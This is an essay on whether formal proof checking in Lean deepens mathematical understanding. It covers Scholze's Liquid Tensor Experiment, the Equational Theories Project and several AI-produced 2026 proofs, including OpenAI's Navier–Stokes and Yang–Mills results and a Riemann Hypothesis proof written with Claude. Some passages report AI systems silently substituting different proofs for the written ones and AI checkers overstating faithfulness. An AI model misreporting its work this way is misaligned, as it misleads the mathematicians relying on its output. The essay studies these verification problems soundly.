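Some mathematicians learned from FunSearch by reading short programs that a machine had written. In formalization, people instead start with a proof they can read and rewrite it in far more detail so that a kernel can check it. Gonthier concluded from his work on the four-colour theorem that this forces people to understand why a proof works. If he is right, machine checking can increase understanding, as long as people do the formalizing. The theorem's author, the people who write the code, or later readers of the proof might benefit.

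### Scholze's challenge

In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, asked users of proof assistants to check a theorem that he thought might be his most important. He and Dustin Clausen had been developing condensed mathematics, which replaces topological spaces, the usual framework for studying continuity, with condensed sets. A condensed set describes a space by how clouds of separate points map onto or into it. For the numbers from 0 to 1, the cloud could be the set of all infinite decimal expansions. Some pairs of expansions, such as 0.0999… and 0.1000…, stand for the same number, and joining all such pairs turns the cloud into the unbroken interval.

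The real numbers were the hardest to fit into the framework. Clausen and Scholze managed it with a class of objects they called liquid vector spaces. Their theorem comes down to showing that certain groups are zero. Roughly, this means that two objects can't combine into a larger one in strange ways.

Most of the reasons Scholze gave for the challenge in *Liquid tensor experiment* concern certainty. He was 99.9% sure of the theorem, but the use of condensed mathematics in real analysis "stands or falls" with it. Others would use the theorem as a black box, so a mistake could go unnoticed. He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof and thought that nobody else had dared to look at the details. Every study group on condensed mathematics that he knew of had stopped before reaching the proof. He also knew that he could be persuasive when he was wrong. He had twice received full marks for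 a false solution in selection exams for the mathematical olympiad, and some top mathematicians had once accepted a proof of his that contained a fatal mistake.

Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that Johan Commelin, who went on to lead the project, feared spending two years on the proof only for other mathematicians to say that Scholze had already proved it. He asked Scholze to vouch publicly for the importance of the work, and Scholze issued the challenge in response.

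### The blueprint and the two stages

By 20 January 2021, Commelin, Adam Topaz and Kevin Buzzard had written the statement of the theorem in Lean. That day, in the Lean users' chat thread *liquid tensor experiment*, Commelin (2021) divided the remaining work into two independent parts. One was the technical core of the argument, the proof of Theorem 9.4 in Scholze's lecture notes.

The team worked from a blueprint, a detailed proof in ordinary mathematical language, divided into definitions and small lemmas. Software by Patrick Massot links each piece to its Lean counterpart and draws a coloured graph showing how the pieces depend on each other and which are finished. A volunteer can then prove one lemma without mastering the rest. Commelin and Massot edited and expanded Scholze's notes into the *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Scholze, 2023).

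The team reached its first milestone, a combination of Theorems 9.4 and 9.5, in June 2021. According to an update in the Lean community's *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, this establishes weak bounded exactness for a certain system of spaces and maps. Exactness means that whatever one map sends to zero comes from the map before it. The weaker condition allows some loss within explicit bounds. Getting from there to the main theorem took another year and a great deal of general theory that Lean's library didn't yet contain. The team finished on 14 July 2022, and the Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) names 18 people who worked on the formalization.

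### What Scholze and the team learned

Halfway through the project, Scholze asked himself in a blog post whether he had learned any mathematics from it. His answer, which Jeremy Avigad quotes in *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023), was "Yes!" He gave two examples.

One was a simplification that Commelin found. The original proof uses the Breen–Deligne resolution, a way of breaking down a group into simpler pieces. The proof that this resolution exists relies on stable homotopy theory, a distant and difficult field. The team didn't want to formalize that field just to get started on Theorem 9.4, so it listed the few properties of the resolution that the original proof uses and assumed them. Commelin then noticed that a simple, explicit construction has all of these properties, so the rest of the proof could use it and avoid stable homotopy theory.

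Scholze also learned why his own proof works. Liquid vector spaces involve a way of measuring size that depends on a number *p* between 0 and 1, and the corresponding balls are not convex. For *p* = 1/2, the unit ball in the plane contains the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the point halfway between them, because √0.5 + √0.5 is about 1.41, which is more than 1. The proof moves from the real numbers to a system of series with whole-number coefficients, and Scholze wrote that he hadn't understood why this was necessary when he issued the challenge. The team then had to formalize some convex geometry for one of the lemmas, which made him realize that the proof turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers.

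Scholze's account is the best evidence that formalization can help a theorem's author, because he named a specific idea that other mathematicians can examine. The formalization also helped the participants, since Commelin must have understood the argument well to simplify it. In *What is the point of computers?* (2021), Kevin Buzzard also credits the formalization with a better understanding of the proof and a simpler argument.

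It isn't clear how much of this was due to the computer. Lean did catch some imprecisions. Andrew Granville recounts in *Accepted proofs* (2023) that the proof had assumed that a certain set of numbers contains its own lower limit, which it need not, and Scholze's argument needed some modification. But Granville thinks the process resembled what happens when mathematicians check one another's work and ask pedantic questions. Peter Woit of Columbia University recalls in *Various Math Items* that when he first heard of the challenge, he took it for a clever plot to get other people to work out the details of the proof. He expected them to end up with a proof checked by people and never get to a computer check. He was wrong about the computer check, but Scholze's insight did come from the preparation for it.

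It is harder to say whether later readers benefited. Granville puts the formal proof at tens of thousands of lines, about 20 times the length of the original, and hardly anyone will read it to learn the mathematics. The blueprint is far more readable and avoids stable homotopy theory. A study group that gave up on Scholze's notes might get through the blueprint, but nobody seems to have reported whether any has.

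Other authors describe similar benefits. According to Avigad, Hales used Gonthier's account of flat maps to rewrite parts of the proof of the Kepler conjecture, and methods from Flyspeck then helped him prove other old conjectures about packings. *Diophantine Equations over ℤ* (2025) reports that the researchers formalized its theorem about whole-number equations while still writing the paper. When they deleted one of the theorem's original assumptions from the code, the proof assistant marked every place where the proof had relied on it, and they ended up with a more general theorem. The formalization also helped readers, because the researchers modelled one of the paper's ordinary proofs on the finished formal proof.

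### The Equational Theories Project

Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to answer about 22 million small questions that nobody had answered before. The participants therefore had no known proof from which to write a blueprint in advance.

The questions concern magmas. A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements into a third. A law is an equation that holds for all elements, such as the commutative law *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*. There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times. For each ordered pair of different laws, the participants asked whether every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. This gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

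Some of the answers are easy to see. If *x* = *y* ◇ *z* holds for all *x*, *y* and *z*, then every element equals the same product, so the magma has only one element and satisfies every law. In all, 1,496 of the laws allow only one element. To show that one law doesn't imply another, one needs a magma that satisfies the first but not the second. For example, let *x* ◇ *y* = −*x* − *y* on the integers. This operation is commutative, but (1 ◇ 2) ◇ 3 is 0 and 1 ◇ (2 ◇ 3) is 4, so the commutative law doesn't imply the associative law.

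About 8.2 million of the implications are true and 13.9 million are false. The participants proved 10,657 implications directly in Lean and refuted 586,925, and programs outside Lean derived the rest from these. For example, if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, and reversing the order of every product in a true implication gives another true implication. The participants proved almost all of the true implications with automated theorem provers, which are conventional search programs and not language models. A typical proof assumes that the implication is false and combines equations until it reaches an element that differs from itself. For the false implications, computers searched through small multiplication tables and simple formulas like the one above.

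This left about two dozen refutations that needed special constructions. One of the new methods, called "greedy", fills in an infinite multiplication table entry by entry, under rules chosen so that no entry breaks the law. The hardest case took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. The project reached its main goal on 14 April 2025. The participants also asked the same questions about finite magmas only, and one of these remained open, along with its mirror image.

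Participants learned new mathematics from the project. They found, for instance, a family of magmas whose finite members all seem to have *n*² or 2*n*² elements, though nobody has proved it. They also rewrote a computer's proof that any magma obeying a certain law has only one element, so that people could read it. Researchers had previously known only computer-assisted proofs of this result.

But *The Equational Theories Project* also describes a possible drawback of automation. Because the participants used automated provers early on, they may have missed more interesting human proofs of some implications. For a law known as E854, by contrast, they developed a sophisticated theory and only later found finite counterexamples that did the same job. They write that they would not have found the theory if the counterexamples had come first. In another case they lacked the skill to get an answer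 from the search programs, so they constructed a magma with 232 elements by theoretical means. The smallest one that works has 15 elements.

The project also shows that a group can know far more than any of its members understands. More than fifty people contributed, and the participants list it as an advantage that nobody needed to understand the others' contributions. Lean made this safe by checking each piece. The blueprint became the only comprehensive record of the methods that had worked. A later reader can learn those methods from it, but most of the 22 million answers are only entries in a table.

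### Formalizations written by AI

The participants in the Equational Theories Project had hoped that language models would write many of the proofs, but found automated provers much more effective and largely gave up on the models. This changed quickly, and in September 2025 the company Math Inc. announced that its AI system Gauss had formalized the strong prime number theorem in only three weeks. The theorem estimates how many primes there are up to a given number and bounds the error. Tao and Alex Kontorovich had set this formalization as a goal in January 2024.

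A few months later, Gauss finished a project that people were still working on. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska had proved that in eight dimensions no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the E₈ packing, which fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. She and Sidharth Hariharan began to formalize the proof in March 2024. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the work before the AI took over. Viazovska's proof uses integrals along paths in the complex plane. On paper the exact shape of these paths makes no difference, but Lean's library had the necessary theorem only for rectangles, so the team redrew the paths with right angles. They also had to find an unusual proof of a standard result about modular forms, the highly symmetric functions the argument depends on. These changes required knowing which features of the proof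 matter and which are just convenient.

Gauss started from the team's blueprint and 20,000 lines of Lean and completed the proof in five days, bringing the total to 80,000 lines. This included a step the team had not yet managed, in which a path touches a line where the functions are undefined. Cutting the code to 60,000 lines afterward was harder than generating the proof. Some of Gauss's proofs run to hundreds of lines, others establish that 4 = 2 + 2, and Gauss often repeated an argument where a person would have written a reusable lemma. Hariharan and colleagues could be certain that the theorem was true, but they did not know exactly how Gauss had proved it and were still investigating how closely the code follows the intended proof.

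The team hadn't expected this, because Math Inc. had worked in secret after contributing to the project in November 2025. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, writes that the formal proof is by itself "close to worthless", since nobody had doubted Viazovska's result. The participants had wanted to understand the proof better and to build a library that others could use. They feared that nobody would bother to improve the code once the company had declared the project finished. Math Inc. has since shared the credit and promised to help with the revision. But it also used Gauss to verify the corresponding result in 24 dimensions, with no further input from the team.

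In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, Floris van Doorn says that formalizing a one-page textbook proof by hand takes days or weeks, even if all the concepts are already in the library. Few people will keep doing that when an AI system can do it overnight, and those who stop will lose whatever they used to learn from it. Somebody still has to write the blueprint and tidy the code, and Hariharan and his colleagues have done both. They may learn from Gauss's version of the step they were missing, but tidying code is a different exercise from working out a proof.

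*Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026) argues that formalization by AI can also improve understanding. When the researchers doubted a technical construction, they had an AI system formalize it. In another case, Lean gave them complete confidence in an argument, although they admit that only a Lean expert could have understood their original formal statement. But their clearest example of a new insight has little to do with Lean. One of them discovered a new mechanism behind a recent proof while preparing a talk about it. As in Scholze's case, the understanding came from a person working through the argument.

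### What formalization is for

Part of the disagreement is about what a proof is for. Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia and probably the most persistent critic of formalization, has argued in his newsletter *Silicon Reckoner* and elsewhere that its advocates overrate certainty, when mathematicians mainly want to know why a theorem is true. He also distrusts the influence of technology companies. The Gauss episode supports both points, because a company produced certainty that nobody needed and nearly ended a project that people had joined to gain understanding.

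Many of the defenders agree with Harris about the purpose. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "formalisation": paying close attention to every step to produce a text that people and machines can both read well, and only obtaining code that verifies the final statement. The researchers believe that mathematics will be better off if people choose the first. Avigad similarly thinks that mathematicians will be better off if AI removes some of the tedium and leaves them to enjoy and understand the mathematics, but will have lost something important if it gets in the way of that. He considers it too early to tell which will happen.

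Kontorovich's *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) goes further and suggests that people might need to understand less. When he cites a theorem, he feels responsible for understanding its proof. If every assumption and conclusion were explicit and checked, mathematicians could build on results as modules without understanding each proof, much as Scholze expected others to use his theorem as a black box. This could give them time to understand more of the subject as a whole. But fewer people would read the proofs inside the modules, and Scholze found his explanation by looking inside one. Kontorovich thinks the outcome depends on whether the tools strengthen human intuition or replace it.

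### Surveys and classroom studies

Nearly all the evidence that formalization increases understanding comes from people who chose to spend months or years on it. Those who found it a waste of time are less likely to write about it. Testimony about a particular idea, like Scholze's, is stronger evidence than a general statement that the work was illuminating, but even he can't say whether he would have found the idea by going through the proof with a patient colleague.

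Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, surveyed 31 mathematics students and researchers in late 2025. Two thirds of the 27 who gave a usable answer about how they wanted to work with AI wanted to keep high-level control. In a separate experiment, seven people each tried to formalize three proofs on their own and three with any AI tools they liked. With the tools, their chance of getting both the statement and the proof right rose by about 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 50), and the time they took did not differ significantly. Accuracy and time are weak evidence of how well they understood the proofs afterwards. The participant who relied on AI most heavily had little experience and solved only one problem.

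A few studies have examined the use of Lean in teaching. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) describes an experiment in a first-year course on proof, where some students felt that Lean improved their grasp of rigour, while others struggled with the syntax and the unnatural style of proof. Another study found better understanding overall, but it was unclear whether Lean or the extra practice was responsible. Bottoni, Cattaneo and Saçıkara compared the exam scores of first-year students at the University of Zurich who attended eleven Lean sessions with the scores of those who didn't, and interviewed five who attended and four who didn't (*Teaching "Foundations of Mathematics" with the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2025). The Lean students were volunteers, so a difference in scores could reflect their motivation. Beginners learning what a proof is also have different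 needs from researchers trying to understand a particular proof.

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle the matter. It would randomly assign mathematicians with similar backgrounds to formalize the same unfamiliar proof by hand, supervise an AI system that formalizes it, or study the paper for the same number of hours. Some weeks later, examiners who didn't know the assignments would ask them to explain the main idea, say which assumptions could be dropped, and adapt the argument to a new problem. A second experiment could test later readers the same way, giving some the original paper and others the blueprint. Scholze's proof would be a good choice, since the two versions differ in a known way.

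## OpenAI's 2026 proofs: when the readable paper and the checked proof differ

Hariharan and his colleagues had a written proof of Viazovska's theorem before Gauss finished the Lean code, so they could ask how closely the code followed it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof for which AI systems had written both the paper and the code. A month later three mathematicians showed why Lean's acceptance of the code does not mean that the paper is correct.

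### The Navier–Stokes announcement

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft. Nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

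On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal model had found a singularity. About 10,000 agents running the model worked in parallel and had a proof 88 hours after the first one started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took a further 17 hours to formalize it in Lean. OpenAI released the Lean code and a paper, which NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) describes as a dense, 166-page manuscript drafted by AI.

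Proving any one of four statements would settle the official problem. Statements A and B say that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Statements C and D say that a flow can break down even if it starts smoothly and the force on it is smooth. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. In its solution, the fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity (internal friction) become enormous but nearly cancel, so the force that makes up the difference stays smooth.

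Most people who work on the problem leave out the force. According to Scientific American, experts had assumed the force made no difference until the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa realized it might be enough to break the equations. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls this route to the prize a "controversial loophole". OpenAI's proof doesn't settle whether an unforced flow can break down, and the company doesn't intend to claim the prize.

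The origin of the ideas is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had used forcing to prove a similar result for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and posted the proof the day before OpenAI's announcement. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says it had heard a rumour but saw none of their work until they released it.

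### Comparing the paper with the Lean code

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that people call formalization. One is to find any Lean proof of a given theorem, using a written proof as a guide. The other is to translate the written proof itself, preserving the meaning of every definition, lemma and step, and only this translation gives any assurance about the written proof.

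They illustrate the difference with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and so gives −1 at *x* = 0 instead of 1. When they asked the model to put the proof into Lean, it used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The Lean proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

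They then compared passages of OpenAI's paper with the closest passages of its Lean code. They asked GPT-6 Astra to point out discrepancies and checked both texts by hand, which they call "delicate and highly time consuming".

Their first example concerns a step that undoes a derivative. The step takes a smooth function *F* on a torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined) and finds a function whose derivative in a fixed direction is *F*. It does this by writing *F* as a sum of waves and dividing each wave by a number that depends on its frequency. Some of these numbers are very small, so the result can be much larger than *F*. OpenAI's paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of the result using the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, while the bound in the Lean code uses the first *m* + 5.

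The paper argues that, with four extra derivatives, a wave of frequency *k* contributes at most a constant times 1/(1 + |*k*|)³. The number of frequencies of about a given size grows in proportion to that size, so the contributions have a finite sum. The Lean proof instead uses a sum with a fourth power, which requires another derivative. Both bounds are true, so the mismatch isn't a mistake in the paper, but Lean has checked only the weaker one.

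The second example comes from a proof that two solutions to the same problem must be identical. The proof has to bound the effect of pressure near the edge of a large ball. The bound in OpenAI's paper depends on the size of the difference between the two flows, while the bound in the Lean code also depends on how sharply that difference varies. To justify its bound, the paper cites a general theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, whereas the Lean proof uses an easier special case.

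Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean's check establishes the theorem and make no claim about whether the paper is correct. They conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. OpenAI thereby concedes the main point, because if there are two proofs, Lean has checked one while mathematicians have spent the autumn trying to read the other.

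The evidence is limited to two supporting estimates in a long paper, documented by a study that was looking for differences. The paper and the code could still share the same vortex and overall plan. The two mismatches show that the code isn't a faithful translation of the paper, but not how much the two proofs differ overall.

### Why the readable version needs its own check

The mismatches arise from how AI systems formalize proofs. The system writes a version in Lean and revises it until Lean accepts it. If a step in the written proof is wrong, or just awkward to formalize, the system can replace it with something else. Lean checks only the code, so it cannot detect the substitution.

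A readable account of a checked proof therefore has to be checked separately. A blueprint like the one for Scholze's theorem would help, because a reader comparing its lemmas with the linked Lean code would notice the difference between four derivatives and five. They would still have to read the arguments to find out whether those match.

AI systems can help with the comparison, as GPT-6 Astra did here when mathematicians asked it about particular passages. They are less reliable when nobody checks their work. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who examined one book in which Meta counted 56% of the statements as formalized. He couldn't find one without a fatal error.

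Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because deciding whether a definition makes sense can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result is about all possible texts, so people can still check a particular paper.

### The 722 manuscripts and the results of 26 October

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI withdrew three the next day, because a sign error in one had invalidated an argument and a construction that the other two relied on. Of the remaining 719, OpenAI says it has formalized the main result of 300, or about 42%. For the other 419, readers have only the text. Even for the 300, a formal proof of the main result doesn't show that the manuscript's own argument is right.

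OpenAI announced three further results on 26 October and handled each differently. One is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. A Kakeya set contains a needle pointing in every direction and can have zero volume, but according to the conjecture it must still have the full dimension of the space. Mathematicians had proved this only up to three dimensions. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes the manuscript as a proof of Sogge's local smoothing conjecture about waves, which mathematicians already knew would imply the Kakeya conjecture. OpenAI published the manuscript and left others to explain it.

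The second result is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is, roughly, that the worst-case time any algorithm needs to solve the kind of problem SAT solvers tackle grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of papers rely on it, and if it is false, faster algorithms may exist for many problems. OpenAI released this output too, and asked a group of experts, including the scientists who proposed the hypothesis, to write explanations of the disproof.

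The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe every fundamental force except gravity. The Millennium Prize Problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists. It gave its 1,147-page text to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private while they reviewed it.

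### The Yang–Mills review

OpenAI's models had produced the text by 9 September, and the formalization was finished on 16 October. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), Peter Woit quotes these dates from the announcement and reports that the mathematicians advising OpenAI on releasing results called for the material to be released immediately.

Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* on 3 November that they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean code match the standard ones and whether the code agrees with the text. A week later they said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean. They did not publish the text, which they said they did "not claim to fully understand".

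On 25 November Douglas and colleagues released the rest, including the text, and marked each item as unassessed. They also disclosed that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructs is Yang–Mills theory. Lean cannot detect this kind of fault, so the physicists wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on.

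Whether this solves half of the prize problem is disputed. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit points out that the official description excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" unless one also establishes properties of the limit. A compactness argument takes a sequence of approximations and shows that some of them converge to a limit, without showing what the limit is like. It might be a theory in which particles don't interact. Woit says OpenAI has proved existence only in this weak sense. The committee's stronger tests were meant to rule out the wrong kind of limit, but Woit had not changed his mind when he responded to the full release in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*.

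Douglas and colleagues argue from their experience that important claims should be checked before release, and they did find faults that a press release would have hidden. But during that month outsiders couldn't examine the text behind a widely publicized claim. Hansen's team could compare OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its code only because both were public. Woit also reports that, within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of it. Those explanations need checking too, since translating Lean into English can go wrong just as easily as translating English into Lean.

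### How mathematicians responded

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published the statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that solving problems is only a means to conceptual understanding, and that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. Terence Tao made a similar argument on 9 October in his Caltech lecture "Math 2.0". He described open problems as "lighthouses" that guide exploration, and said that failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the final solution. In his view, further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" now harms mathematics.

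Some researchers already have to work with results they can't follow. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), summarizing a Financial Times report, described Kim, a postdoctoral number theorist in London who discovered in October that one of OpenAI's proofs bore directly on his research. The proof simplified his work but gave no intelligible reason why the result is true, and he didn't know whether anyone understood it yet. His supervisor, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London, stressed that mathematicians need to know why an answer is right. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes", leaving young researchers little time to adapt.

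Others think the gains are worth having even before the explanations arrive. Marcus du Sautoy told the Financial Times that AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that without it he would probably have died not knowing the answer. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the result a milestone in the history of mathematics, but also raises questions about credit and access. Edward Witten, who helped write the official Yang–Mills problem, also called the Yang–Mills proof a milestone in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. He noted that it builds on methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the AI system supplied the labour missing from a programme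 whose ideas people already understood.

A certificate also helps people decide what to read. Woit calls much of OpenAI's output "slop" but grants that a Lean-verified proof of something new and important may be worth digging through. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the Navier–Stokes paper "is not written for humans" and doesn't yet teach much, but he thinks it could advance the field after serious rewriting. Months earlier, Kevin Buzzard told Live Science (*Proof by intimidation*, 2026) that mathematics already has 20-author papers that nobody understands as a whole, and that this is fine.

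Even so, Buzzard said at the Royal Society on 29 October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job. OpenAI now leaves some of the remaining work to its expert groups. It says it will seek no academic credit for its models' discoveries, and the people who explain them will get the credit for what they write.

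## The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

Mathematicians could at least compare OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code. When Levent Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026, he released only code.

The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs and encodes how the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann Hypothesis is that every input where the function equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis matters because it gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

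### Alpöge's announcement

Alpöge, a number theorist who was a junior fellow at Harvard before he joined Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website with a link to 175,187 Lean files that he had written with Claude. An online map of the files, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, shows a total of 17,374,215 lines. The Chinese site ITHome reported in *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* that only one of the files contains comments.

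The code proves five theorems, including the Riemann Hypothesis and the corresponding statement for Dirichlet *L*-functions. These functions are relatives of the zeta function, and mathematicians use them to study, for example, how many primes end in 7. People call this second result the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, although Alpöge's theorems don't cover still broader versions.

*リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (Head Topics, 2026) reports the note's timeline. Work began in earnest on 6 October, and the breakthrough came on 15 November, when Alpöge and Claude combined several existing methods. They reached the generalized version a day later. Alpöge says that he steered the research but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". One idea he credits to Claude concerns theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. The proof uses a long chain of them, and according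 to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested making the chain's length the square root of a quantity *X* in the argument.

Alpöge doesn't claim to understand the whole proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He said he was particularly weak on higher-rank automorphic forms. Much of the proof depends on automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions, and the symmetries of the higher-rank ones come from larger matrices. He warned that some of his descriptions might need correction, and he hopes to simplify the argument and explain it properly.

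The note also gave the length of the written proof as more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure. On 23 November Alpöge said on X that the figure was a joke and apologized for the confusion. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that he also admitted the code contains a lot of unnecessary material. The code's length is therefore poor evidence of how complicated the argument is.

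### The statement

Claimed proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis appear every year and are almost always wrong. Anthropic was also about to go public when Alpöge made his claim, so outsiders had good reason to check it themselves. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had published the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to claims that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it. It lists four questions to ask, especially when an AI system wrote the code. The communities that develop Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, answered them one by one on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

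Buzzard first asks whether the statement in Lean means the same as the theorem. He gives a two-line Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false. Lean accepts it as meaningful but would reject any proof of it.

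A Lean expert would spot this mistake at once, but some statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would most likely have made it false. He also estimates that, of the 290 OpenAI manuscripts with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the main theorem. If so, OpenAI has formalized the main results of about 250 manuscripts, fewer than the 300 reported in October.

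Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann Hypothesis that experts had vetted, so nobody had to rely on such indirect evidence. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that for every complex number *s*, if the zeta function is 0 at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Since *n* starts at 0, the numbers −2(*n* + 1) are exactly the trivial zeros, and 1 is the only point at which the zeta function has no value.

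Alpöge and Claude wrote the statements of the other four theorems themselves. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, reproduces all five statements in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and explains why they correctly express the intended theorems. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. An error in the definition would probably have made such derivations fail.

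### Compiling the code and matching the theorem

Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process every file without an error. This can be hard to check. When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, Buzzard ran out of memory trying to compile the code on his own machine. He told the company that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also isolated the code from the rest of his system, because a program written by an AI could in theory delete his files.

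*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors on the day of the announcement. Sutherland also confirmed that his copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, which ruled out a proof that succeeds only because somebody has tampered with the library. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code, and they all got the same file when they exported the proof.

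Code that compiles can still prove the wrong thing. It might redefine a term or add the desired conclusion as an axiom. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore wrote a separate file that contains only the theorem's statement and depends only on Mathlib. Two independently written tools found that this statement matches the theorem Alpöge's code proves. Sutherland also had Lean list the axioms behind each of the five theorems, which were only the three standard ones on which most mathematics in Lean rests. Rubinstein searched the source files for anything else that could introduce an unproved assumption and found nothing.

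Errors seem to be more common in statements than in proofs. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports what happened when the owner of a small website applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files prove.

### The independent checkers

The remaining question is whether the proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files, but a bug in the kernel had come to light that July, giving mathematicians a new reason not to rely on it alone. The Hindustan Times pointed out that people have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

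Sutherland ran several of these checkers. A kernel called nanoda, written in Rust, accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, lean4lean, at first accepted all but five files. Those five exceeded its step limit and passed when Sutherland raised it. A third, con-leche, took just over three minutes. It and its relative con-ron come with formal proofs that they never accept a false theorem, assuming that the usual axioms of set theory are sound. Older versions of both neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they couldn't handle one kind of definition in it.

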